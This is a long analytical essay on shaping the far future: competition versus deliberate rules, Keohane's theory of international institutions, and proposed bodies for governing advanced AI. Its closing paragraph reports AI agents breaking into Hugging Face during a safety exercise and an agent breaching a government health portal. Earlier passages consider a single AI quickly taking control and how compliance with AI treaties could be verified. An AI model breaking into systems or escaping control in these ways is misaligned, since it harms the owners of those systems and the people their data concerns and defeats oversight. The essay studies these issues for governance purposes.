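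The assumption's plausibility depends on what counts as an evolutionary future. Assadi told Hear This Idea that he cares mainly about whether anybody has a real opportunity to choose. By that standard, the assumption is close to true by definition, since without any of the three conditions nobody has much control. But the definition in his paper also requires the world to develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Uncontrolled competition might produce something people would have liked, so under this definition the assumption needs evidence about where competition leads.

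### Why costly practices survive

Competition seems fairly weak at present. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks that nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules would make those countries more competitive. People have fewer children than they could afford. Religions and constitutions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

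Zvi thinks that people who despair about competition treat it as nearly perfect, so that anyone unwilling to sacrifice everything for an advantage must lose. Real competition usually lets people forgo some advantages without losing. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and argues that his conclusions look much too pessimistic if people are, say, 95 per cent selfish. This is a good reply where a little generosity is enough to keep people cooperating, but it doesn't help in the example of the two growth rates, where the generous majority loses because generosity costs money.

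Assadi accepts that people have unusual freedom now, but he doubts that it will last. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow faster than populations and people can keep habits and beliefs that do nothing for their survival. A fisherman living at subsistence cannot be wrong for long about where the fish are. Even apparently strange beliefs may have been useful in poorer societies. Assadi mentions caribou hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt, which kept the caribou from learning the hunters' habits. He adds that one would need a list of all beliefs to know how typical such cases are.

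If there is a best possible way to grow food or run a computer, technology must eventually stop improving much. Incomes would then fall back towards subsistence if the population kept growing. Slower technological change would also give competition more time to work. At present, a country may have the best institutions for one technology, but everyone may move on to another before that advantage has much effect.

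The step about population is the weakest. Groups with many children, such as the Amish, might make up an ever larger share of humanity, but children often leave the group they grew up in. If couples in a strict sect have ten children and eight of them leave, the sect only replaces itself. Assadi considers the question open. Digital minds could bring back subsistence much faster, since copying them would not require raising children.

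### Might an unchosen future be good?

Hanson has written at length about a future in which software copies of human brains do most of the work and earn barely enough to keep running. In a post that Slate Star Codex Abridged reprints, Alexander reports that Hanson regards this future as "not necessarily so bad". Alexander strongly disagrees. He thinks intense competition, together with the power to edit minds, would remove love, family, art and anything else that didn't directly increase output.

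Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging how such a life would feel by asking whether we would be happy if we worked constantly and never saw our families again. The workers would have different minds, and might enjoy a life that we would hate. But if fear made them more productive than enjoyment did, competition would favour fearful workers.

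Assadi leaves the quality of these lives for later research. His reply to the more hopeful view is that success and goodness are different properties, and it would be strange if they always went together, although competition has helped to produce many good things and what succeeds may often be good. Even a future full of contented workers could therefore fall far short of the best one, a loss that the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls "value erosion". Assadi thinks it could be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

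People also set up competition on purpose. Legislatures let companies compete for customers, and constitutions make politicians compete for votes. Assadi doesn't count this as evolutionary, since somebody chose it for a reason. The clothing manufacturer could pay his workers more if a minimum wage applied to all his rivals, and the companies would still compete on design and quality. Someone who takes the incentive approach can therefore keep competition and change what it rewards. This is harder between states, because no legislature sets the terms.

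### The difficulty of stopping it

Assadi measures how tractable the problem is as the risk if people do nothing minus the risk if they make an effort, and he suspects the difference is small. The more history depends on competition, the less anyone's decisions affect it, including those of people trying to stop competition. Someone who finds the farming example very persuasive should therefore probably be more pessimistic about changing what happens next.

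Defenders of the direct approach can add that an evolutionary future might take centuries to develop, giving people time to deal with it later. But they might be too late if early settlers of space had already gained a permanent lead, or if digital minds had changed within a few years.

Attempts to stop competition could also do harm. In a passage that Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reprints, Alexander describes a trade-off between failed coordination and tyranny: a single ruler could solve every coordination problem, but might be a tyrant like Stalin. Hanson worries that a world government might decay with age, as firms, legal systems and software all seem to, and that no rival would exist to replace it. Assadi thinks that moving towards world government would increase the risk of global tyranny, and suggests that promoting coordination between states may be more promising.

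## The argument from uncertainty and disagreement for working on rules

People who doubt that competition will spoil the future may still want to work on rules. They may not know which future would be best, or they may be sure of their answer while others are just as sure of a different one. More knowledge might end the uncertainty, but people who agree on every fact can still want different things. Rules can help in either case because people with different aims can use the same ones. For example, drivers all benefit from keeping to the same side of the road, and they don't have to agree on where to go.

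### Choosing rules before knowing who will benefit

The comparison with traffic comes from Brennan and Buchanan's *The Reason of Rules* (1985). The two economists don't dismiss efforts to make people morally better, but they doubt that these have achieved much. They propose instead to take people as they are and limit what each may do to the others. Under suitable laws, for example, a baker who cares only about his income still feeds his customers. Nobody could list in advance everything a market will produce, since much of it depends on ideas people haven't had yet. Whoever chooses the market's rules therefore can't choose them for the sake of particular products.

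Brennan and Buchanan also think people can agree on rules more easily than on results. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the government's support for milk prices, because he knows what it would cost him. He might still back a rule against political interference with any price. He would lose on milk but might save on other things he buys, and he can't easily work out whether he would gain overall. The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for anyone to tell whether it will favour them. People who can't tell tend to prefer rules they would find acceptable whatever their circumstances turned out to be.

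Another of their examples is two drivers who meet at a crossroads every morning. Suppose that whoever gives way waits ten seconds, and that without a rule both hesitate for twenty. If Ann comes from Ben's right on nine mornings out of ten, then under "give way to the right" she waits an average of 1 second a day and Ben waits 9. "Give way to the left" reverses the figures. Both prefer either rule to none, but they will argue about which to have. If each expects to come from the right half the time, each expects to wait an average of 5 seconds under either rule, so neither has a reason to prefer one to the other.

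Nobody knows whether their great-grandchildren will be rich or poor, so rules for the distant future ought to be fairly easy to agree on. But such rules usually take effect immediately, and a government with the best rockets knows that it would gain if whoever reached an asteroid first could keep it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, suggests that states could get round this by accepting limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once the space economy had grown to 1 per cent of the Earth's. No government can be sure who will be ahead by then, although those ahead today are more likely to be.

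Brennan and Buchanan consider a rule legitimate if everybody living under it could have agreed to it. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* leaves open whether uncertainty brings people close enough to agree. Future people can't take part, but the agreement is hypothetical, so their absence doesn't defeat the argument. Someone alive now still has to judge what they would have accepted.

### Just institutions and private lives

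The philosopher John Rawls used a stricter device, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing anything about who they will be. An essay in Liberty Matters (2013) points out that for both Rawls and Buchanan, rules have authority because people would choose them under fair conditions, and nobody has to prove beforehand that the rules are right.

Rawls also divided the work of justice between institutions and the people who live under them. Liberals often appeal to a division of this kind, as Halliday (2013) notes in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, a review of Kok-Chor Tan's book of that name. According to *Institutions and Social Justice*, Rawls wanted the rules of a society to produce the results that his principles describe, but for the most part asked individuals only to comply with just institutions and support them. In a just society, a cellist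 can spend her life on music and her neighbour can spend his on prayer, provided they pay their taxes and do their part as citizens. They need not agree about the best way to live, because the tax system regulates the distribution of income.

Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, justifies the division on the grounds that no one acting alone can secure a decent income for everyone in a country, since it depends on what millions of others do. On this view, if taxes on the rich are too low, rich citizens have a duty of justice to campaign for a better law, but not to hand over the difference themselves. Rawls held that people have a natural duty to support existing just institutions and to help create them where they are lacking.

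### Neighbours with foreign values

Hanson's blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) argues that if robots get what they want by trading under a law that both humans and robots accept, their values matter much less. He wrote it after a workshop at which two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where people wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and didn't rob or kill them, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thought they should judge robots in much the same way.

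Whether this works depends on each side's chance of winning and how much a war would destroy. Suppose two groups have opposite plans for the world's resources, and a war between them would destroy a third of everything. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect a third of the original total from fighting and half from a peaceful split, so both do better by splitting, even if neither approves of the other's plans. A group with a 90 per cent chance of winning can expect 60 per cent from war, so it would want a larger share. A group that was sure to win without any damage would have no selfish reason to offer the other side anything.

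Robots far more capable than people might be in that last position. Hanson compares the human situation then to that of a retiree choosing a country to live in, who has little labour to sell and depends on the residents to respect her savings. He hopes robots will use the same law among themselves as with people. Presumably they would then be reluctant to weaken it, since it would also protect them from one another. But slaveholding societies enforced contracts between free people for centuries while denying slaves the protection of the same courts. One reader commented under the post that Hanson's law would need effective ways to prevent centralised power.

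Another reader asked why someone who could build robots that value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a second blogger accepts that a machine that wanted to please you would be better than one that merely traded with you. But outsiders could not easily check what it wanted. It is hard enough to find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and almost impossible to tell whether its policy was close to the best by some agreed set of values. People therefore choose friends for their values and control companies by law. The blogger thinks values would matter most if a single AI quickly took control of everything, because the rest of humanity would then have no say.

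Hanson's law also does nothing about slow competition. It would stop the reinvestors in the earlier example from stealing the majority's wealth, but they could still outgrow the majority without breaking the law.

### Institutions and the very long run

The philosophers Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett (not the Barrett of the ten-state model) begin with the number of people who might live in the future. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023), they define institutional longtermism as the view that we should often give significant weight to long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. They made bolder claims in an earlier version, *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022). There they called a better long-term future a key moral priority in building institutions, and claimed that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than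 for individuals, whereas in the published chapter they say that it may be.

Some of Schmidt and Barrett's reasons are empirical. Governments can pass laws and spend a lot of money; the US federal budget for 2022 was about $6 trillion. Good institutions also help with most large problems, so they are useful even when we don't know which problem will come next. A health ministry that collects honest information and acts on it can respond to a new virus. Institutions also shape later ones. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that inclusive economies often generate inclusive politics, which keeps the economy inclusive, while an elite that extracts wealth can capture politics and protect its position. The technologies that could make lock-in possible might also make these effects larger and longer-lasting.

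Their other reasons answer familiar objections to asking individuals to help distant people. One person's effort may make no difference unless others join in, but getting people to act together is part of an institution's job. An individual may also have to gamble on tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, so someone who maximises expected lives saved would choose it over saving 100 people for certain, which many philosophers find fanatical. A legislature that votes to stockpile vaccines has a much better chance of success. There is also less reason to worry about asking too much of a legislature, because it has no personal projects to sacrifice. And although we expect parents to favour their own children, we expect legislators not to favour their families when they write laws.

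This is a good argument about what legislatures should care about, but a weaker one about where a donor should send her money. She may have only a small chance of changing the law, so the worries about gambling and wasted effort apply to her. Barrett and Schmidt conceded this possibility in 2022, and they say in a note in the published chapter that they are not advising individual longtermists to concentrate on institutional change.

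They are also more confident about the next few thousand years than about the next million. Suppose humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century. Removing this century's risk raises the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive from 9 to 10. If the risk will drop to one in a million per century after this one, removing this century's risk adds about 100,000 centuries. An institution that prevents extinction now therefore has an enormous effect only if the danger is temporary, which is a controversial assumption. Individual longtermists need that assumption too. Institutions that improve people's lives over the next few thousand years would be worth having without it.

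### Viatopia

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes an aim somewhere between good procedures and a particular outcome. Viatopia is his name for a stage along the way, at which society is on track to end up with something close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He wrote the essay with superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) in mind, and thinks almost nobody has described what should come after it.

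MacAskill rejects two other ways of thinking about the future. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim at it, but most past utopias look dreadful to later readers. The philosopher Karl Popper favoured "piecemeal engineering", dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much about this approach but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. People lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground and look around, even if they don't know where they should end up.

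Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for a whole society, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also suggests conditions that help a society choose well, such as people who are willing to reflect on their values and debates in which better arguments win over time. An example is the "long reflection" that he and Ord have promoted, a safe and stable period in which humanity would work out what kind of future to aim for.

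An earlier definition of viatopia, quoted in *Why Viatopia is Important*, required only that society "can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". A rich, free and peaceful society might meet that standard and then waste its opportunities. It would fail the 2026 definition, which requires society to be on track for such outcomes. Judging whether a society is on track takes at least a rough idea of which futures are near the best, so the newer definition makes viatopia more like an outcome to aim at.

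The difference matters more if *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) is right that even a future of abundance could easily fall short of the best, because few possible futures are that good. Keeping every option open would then be a poor strategy unless people also became better at choosing between them. Some of the *Better Futures* proposals would therefore delay irreversible decisions, and others would influence how people make them. MacAskill expects many of these proposals to prove misguided or even harmful.

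### Do institutions deserve special treatment?

Rawls's division of labour means that justice makes different demands on a tax code and on a taxpayer. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, describes this view as dualism and names Liam Murphy and G. A. Cohen among its critics. Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, argues that the same basic principles apply to institutions and to personal conduct. He accepts that institutions can lighten the burden on individuals, but thinks they matter because of what they achieve. On his view, people in an unjust society who want to reduce suffering should use whichever means works best, and they may often do more by acting directly than by seeking reform.

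Suppose the donor worried about pandemics could spend the same money on air filters or on a campaign for a law making laboratories liable for accidents. If passed, the law would do a hundred times as much good as the filters. A campaign with a 1 in 50 chance of success would then do twice as much good as the filters in expectation, and one with a 1 in 200 chance would do half as much.

Valentini's point about taxes is one reply, and she adds that no individual can foresee how a contribution will combine with what everyone else does. But the rest of her argument supports Murphy. She thinks the natural duty of justice demands less of people as more of those around them ignore it, since nobody has to do their share when it would plainly be pointless. The world at large has no institution that can secure everyone's basic needs, so there she relies mostly on beneficence, the duty to help others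 with one's own resources. Rawls's duty therefore gives little support for building global institutions.

Schmidt and Barrett don't need that duty, because their main argument already rests on the amount of good that institutions do. They could accept Murphy's principle and argue about how much good each option does. A defender of rules can also point out that people who always use whichever means seems best are hard to rely on. If a laboratory director follows safety rules only when her own estimate favours them, an inspector has to check her estimates as well as the laboratory's locks. Murphy could count this as another disadvantage of breaking rules, but it is easy to overlook when comparing one campaign with one order of filters.

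### Can people choose rules without knowing what is good?

Every argument for rules depends on some view of what matters. Brennan and Buchanan treat individual people as the only source of value and count them all as moral equals. Someone who thinks a forest matters in itself would reject that premise, and even those who accept it must decide whether unborn people or digital minds belong to the community. Hanson's law would protect whatever property people owned when it took effect. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, which requires somebody to judge which arguments are better.

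Aiming at justice doesn't avoid the problem. Schmidt and Barrett argue that a duty to reduce injustice in the far future seems to favour extinction, because a world without people would contain no injustice. A duty to increase the total amount of justice seems to favour a larger population, although few would say that a country is more just because it has more people. They conclude that justice needs its own population ethics.

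The reply is that choosing rules takes much less agreement than choosing a future. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a libertarian may have very different ideas of the best possible world, but all of them can prefer peace to war and a government that corrects its mistakes to one that hides them. The argument works well for rules against violence and fraud, but badly for whether a digital mind can vote, because the people making the rules have to answer yes or no, and digital minds can't vote while the decision is put off.

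### Are rules any easier to predict?

People in 1500 could not have designed a telephone, and they may not have been able to foresee the effects of a new constitution either. Mistakes in rules may also do more harm. A donor who buys useless filters loses her money, while a bad law applies to everyone and may last longer than the people who made it. Brennan and Buchanan add that changing a rule is riskier than choosing one for the first time. Even if driving on the right is better, a country that drives on the left may do better to keep its rule, because its drivers already know what to expect from one another.

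Still, it is sometimes possible to predict a rule's general effect without predicting particular events. The people who first made everyone drive on the same side of the road could expect fewer collisions without knowing where anyone would go. Such predictions are less reliable for an institution that has to keep working under unfamiliar technology and politics, and whether reforms last is a separate question.

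Schmidt and Barrett's answer is to build institutions that are "better at getting better" through experiments and learning, so that the founders need not get everything right. MacAskill and Assadi want reauthorisation clauses in treaties, and Forethought would also put them in major new laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson went further, telling James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements came into force four years after that.

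Expiry dates make planning harder, since people can plan around a rule only if they expect it to last. They also affect whether people agree to the rule. If Brennan and Buchanan are right, permanence should make agreement easier, because nobody knows which side of a lasting rule they will end up on. But according to Forethought, Intelsat benefited from having temporary terms at first, because they made countries other than the United States more willing to join. A government that can't guess how it will fare may want a fair rule that lasts, while one that is weak now and expects to grow stronger will want the chance to renegotiate.

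## The case for intergovernmental bodies

Governments often join international bodies without knowing how much membership will require of them. Members of the International Energy Agency promise to share oil in an emergency under a fixed formula. They can guess which of them will have oil to spare, but not how much they will have to give up. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), compared such decisions to choosing behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, although governments know much more about their prospects than Rawls's imaginary people do.

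Supporters of intergovernmental bodies argue that national policy is not enough, because a virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country can spread to countries whose own laboratories are safe. A world government could make the rules for every laboratory, but it might become a permanent tyranny. An intergovernmental body with no army of its own carries much less of that risk, but its supporters have to explain how it could achieve anything. Keohane tried to do this without assuming any goodwill, in a theory where governments are selfish and weigh the advantages and disadvantages of everything they do.

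### Why selfish governments miss good bargains

Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing in a laundry's yard. The laundry could enclose its yard for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law allows the soot, the laundry can pay the factory $15,000 to stop it, and each ends up $5,000 better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people in this position would reach a bargain like this without a government to impose it.

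States would hardly need international bodies if they could do the same, but Coase assumed that the law settles who is liable for what, that everyone has perfect information and that there are no transaction costs. Keohane points out that none of these conditions holds between states. Bargains among more than two parties can also be unstable. If any two of three states can divide a prize between them, the state left out can always offer one of the others a larger share, so the bargaining may never end.

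Keohane therefore sees international institutions as partial substitutes for the conditions Coase assumed. He calls them "regimes", a term that covers the principles and rules in an area such as trade, as well as any organisation that administers them. Regimes can do more to improve information and make bargaining easier than to establish legal liability, since a sovereign state can overturn any rule it dislikes.

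### What a body without force can do

Keohane thinks that supplying information matters most. He borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which the seller of a used car knows whether it is any good and the buyer doesn't. Buyers protect themselves by offering low prices, so the owners of good cars don't sell. Governments have the same trouble when they can't tell whether another government means to keep its promises. A secretariat can give every member the same figures, and officials who work together for years learn how their counterparts think. A secretive government does badly because its partners trust its offers less. Keohane suggests that the leaks American officials complain about make their government's promises easier to assess.

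Checking compliance matters because governments deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose the ten states of the earlier example decide every year whether to pay for disease detection. If all of them pay, each gains 2 a year. A state that secretly stops paying gains 2.7 a year until the others find out, and nothing after that if they all stop too. A government that values next year's gains at 70 per cent of this year's will keep paying if the others would discover its cheating within three years. If it could hide the cheating for four years, it would do better to cheat. Inspectors who shorten the delay can therefore change its decision without any power to punish it. (The other nine would have to carry out a threat that hurts them as well, which they might not do.)

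An international body also reduces the work of bargaining. Ten states negotiating in pairs would need 45 agreements, whereas a standing forum needs one set of rules, which its members can apply to new questions. It also helps them trade favours. A government might accept laboratory inspections in return for cheaper vaccines, but if separate ministries handle the two subjects, the ministry that loses will resist. Keohane observes that governments find such exchanges easier when one body covers both subjects and the same officials deal with them.

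Some intergovernmental bodies offer benefits that only members can get. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, although everyone gains if it prevents a financial collapse. A government that would otherwise let others pay for stability may therefore join so that it can borrow.

Finally, an agreed rule gives governments something to lose by breaking it. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. Considered on its own, a quota might be worthwhile. But it would violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and other governments might then be less willing to buy the country's semiconductors.

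Keohane relies more on reputation than on formal punishment to explain why governments keep their agreements. When he wrote, GATT members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without effect, because each government would rather let another retaliate. Fear of setting a bad precedent is also a weak deterrent, since most of the harm falls on others. A bad reputation hurts the offender directly by making its next agreement harder to get. Citing Heymann, Keohane adds that reputation restrains only those who can't act in secret and whose partners can still retaliate.

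International bodies are hard to set up for the same reasons that make them useful, and this difficulty helps existing ones survive. Members who would all prefer somewhat different rules may keep the ones they have because negotiating new ones would be too difficult. Keohane uses this to explain why the trade and monetary bodies outlived the American dominance that produced them. New bodies often need a dominant state or a sudden crisis, like the oil crisis that led to the International Energy Agency.

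None of this shows that the results are good. Keohane insists that international institutions do not necessarily make the world better off, and that some, such as cartels, exist to benefit their members at outsiders' expense. This is a serious concern for the far future, because future people are outsiders to every negotiation. Two governments could use a well-run body to share the profits of a dangerous technology and leave most of the risk to people not yet born.

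### Mearsheimer's objection

Realists explain world politics mainly by power and by states' fear of one another. Mearsheimer (1994), a realist, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that strong states set up international bodies for their own purposes, so these bodies reflect the distribution of power and have almost no influence of their own. He accepted that NATO had helped to prevent a third world war, but he credited the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he thought NATO merely reflected.

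He also argued that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with their rivals. Suppose an agreement would be worth 10 to one state and 6 to another. The second state would accept if it cared only about its own gain. But if it subtracted twice the gap between the two gains, it would value the agreement at 6 − 8 = −2 and refuse. If the first state could credibly promise to hand over 2, each would get 8 and this objection would disappear.

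*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) replied that governments spend a great deal of money and reputation on these bodies, which would be strange if they made no difference. Mearsheimer attributed this to the anti-realist ideology of American policymakers, but Keohane and Martin found that hard to square with realism's prominence in policy debates. They also noted that in 1990 he had expected the European Community to weaken, and thought NATO might fall apart, once the Soviet threat was gone. By 1995 the European Community had become the European Union and taken in new members, and NATO was planning to expand too. That counts against his forecast, but an organisation can grow without having much effect on what its members do.

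Their main answer was that he had attacked a claim they didn't make. They agreed that no institution can keep the peace regardless of the balance of power. They claimed only that institutions make a difference among states with similar power and interests. A state that knows little about its rivals has to prepare for the worst, so reliable information is valuable even in a world of fearful states. Such information can also ease concerns about relative gains, for example by showing allies what each spends on defence.

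Keohane and Martin cite work by the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who found that relative gains are unlikely to prevent cooperation when more than two states are involved or when the total gains are large. This gives more reason for optimism about disease control, which involves many countries and large common benefits, than about a technology in which two countries are well ahead of everyone else and each thinks that winning would bring military power.

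Mearsheimer answered that a theory which concedes so much to power is no longer an alternative to realism but has been "swallowed up by it". Logan quotes this with approval in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*. Mearsheimer may be right that the theory should be called realism, but that doesn't settle whether founding a body is worth the effort when powerful states share some interest. Ruggie, in *The False Premise of Realism*, notes that American policymakers after 1945 went out of their way to ignore advice like Mearsheimer's.

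Keohane had already accepted part of the objection in 1984. During and after the Second World War, the United States controlled Britain's financial reserves and tightened its hold on Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for trade and money. Britain joined voluntarily, but some of the Britons who agreed to the terms thought them regrettable but necessary. An intergovernmental body for the long-run future would probably also give the strongest countries most of what they wanted. Its supporters have to hope that those countries want to survive and can agree on what threatens them.

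### Proposals from writers on existential risk

80,000 Hours refers readers to an appendix of Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for ideas about global oversight of existential risk. Many of Ord's recommendations would strengthen existing bodies. He wanted states to raise the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly budget from $1.4 million to $80 million, to match the budget of its chemical counterpart, and to let it investigate suspected breaches. He pointed out that an average McDonald's restaurant had a larger budget than the convention. He also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to have more capacity to check nuclear safeguards, and the World Health Organization to have more money and power to detect and control outbreaks.

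Other recommendations would need new rules. Ord wanted all companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for dangerous pathogens. He thought some form of international regulation would be necessary if self-regulation did not reach every company. He suggested looking into whether states could make it an international crime to deliberately or recklessly impose a risk of human extinction. He also called for research on new international institutions, including revolutionary ones, to reduce existential risk, but did not design them.

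*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a 2017 report by Farquhar and other researchers, made similarly modest recommendations. It proposed international rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and joint exercises to prepare for a severe engineered pandemic. The exercises would mainly give governments information about one another, and Keohane would expect an international body to be most useful for providing such information.

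Keohane's theory also supports starting with existing bodies, since their members have already done most of the work of setting them up. But more inspectors won't help much if governments refuse to admit them.

### Five models for advanced AI

The most detailed proposals for international bodies concern advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four: a commission to establish what experts agree on, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the literature and sorts the proposals into seven types, including bodies for emergency response. Both surveys are now mainly useful as history, because governments have since set up some of the simpler bodies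 and researchers have worked out the more ambitious designs in more detail.

| Model | What it would do | Powers | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are | Publishes reports | Governments can ignore it, and AI may change faster than it can report |
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Check that developers keep to agreed limits | Visits sites and reports violations, where states allow it | Software is easier to copy and hide than uranium |
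| Joint laboratory like CERN | Pool money and scientists for research | Runs its own computers and staff | Rivals outside can carry on as before |
| Jointly owned venture like Intelsat | Build advanced AI for its members and share the returns | Controls its own systems | The leading country may want more control than the others will accept |
| Treaty limiting development | Stop or slow the most dangerous work | Sets legal limits, which members enforce | A state that cheats successfully could gain a great deal |

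A panel is the easiest body to set up because it requires the least of its members. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research without telling governments what to do. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a similar effort. It draws on experts from about 30 countries, and its second edition came out in February 2026. A panel might narrow a disagreement about how large a risk is, but it can't help a government that accepts the risk and fears that its rival will go ahead anyway.

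An inspectorate could reduce that fear. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The comparison works because training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find and count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check what such chips are doing. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. An inspectorate that used several methods could still catch a cheat who had defeated one. But much of the equipment does not exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a determined opponent.

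Inspectors would also have to check a data centre without learning its secrets. Governments and companies might fear that inspectors would pass their methods to rivals. The IAEA has a related problem with nuclear sites, but anyone with enough chips could use a stolen AI model almost at once.

The joint laboratory takes its name from CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a European-led laboratory that would develop trustworthy AI. Such a laboratory might do safety research that no company would pay for. Keohane's account suggests it would be hard to sustain, because weak states have the most to gain from sharing research and the least to contribute, and the project fails without strong states. He mentions a study of the International Energy Agency's research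 programme, which found that commercial interests and national rivalries seemed to have blocked much of the cooperation. Particle physicists have found it easier to cooperate, partly because nobody expects a new particle to bring much profit or military advantage.

A leading state could keep more control in a jointly owned venture. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, uses the satellite project as a model for a joint effort to build AI that matches human abilities across the board. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States initially held a majority. Other countries accepted this partly because they would get a satellite network they could not have built alone. Mearsheimer could fairly say that Intelsat reflected American power, but that might be an advantage for an AI project, since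 a leading country is more likely to join on such terms. China would probably not accept a minority share in an American project, so the venture might not ease the most dangerous rivalry. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in one organisation.

A treaty limiting AI development requires the most of governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the computing power used to train any AI system, track the chips, and forbid research likely to lead towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they accept that the political will does not exist and that better methods could make the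 limits less effective. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a cap set at a thousandth of the dangerous level would stop being safe after about ten years. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips.

Heymann's condition on reputation may not hold here. A country that breaks a trade rule still has to deal with the same partners next year, but one that secretly built a superintelligence might no longer care what its partners thought, because they might be unable to punish it. They would have to punish the cheating before it succeeded, so such a treaty depends on very fast detection. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, raised similar problems and never came into force.

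Governments could combine these models. A panel could identify dangerous systems, a treaty could set limits, and an inspectorate could check compliance. Keohane found that new institutions usually grow out of old ones, so a modest start seems sensible if AI develops slowly enough for the later steps to come in time. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) proposed a faster schedule, asking governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

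### What governments have set up

The United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. Their remit excludes military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States, home to the leading AI companies, voting against. The Dialogue brings together governments and other interested groups, and the Assembly scheduled its meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can carry out inspections or make binding rules.

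In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union but not China, began a network of government institutes for testing AI. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. If rival powers each build their own bodies, they may lose one of the benefits Keohane described, a common source of information that both sides trust.

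The United States and China do now have an arrangement of their own. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) puts the two official texts side by side, and they match closely except for the name. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

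According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead. Mearsheimer would expect this concern with relative gains.

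A warning channel requires much less of the two governments than a limit on development would. If an AI system escapes control in one country and attacks a hospital in the other, both governments have reason to want the attacked country to know it was an accident. The danger is real. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later reported a breach of a government health portal by an OpenAI agent.

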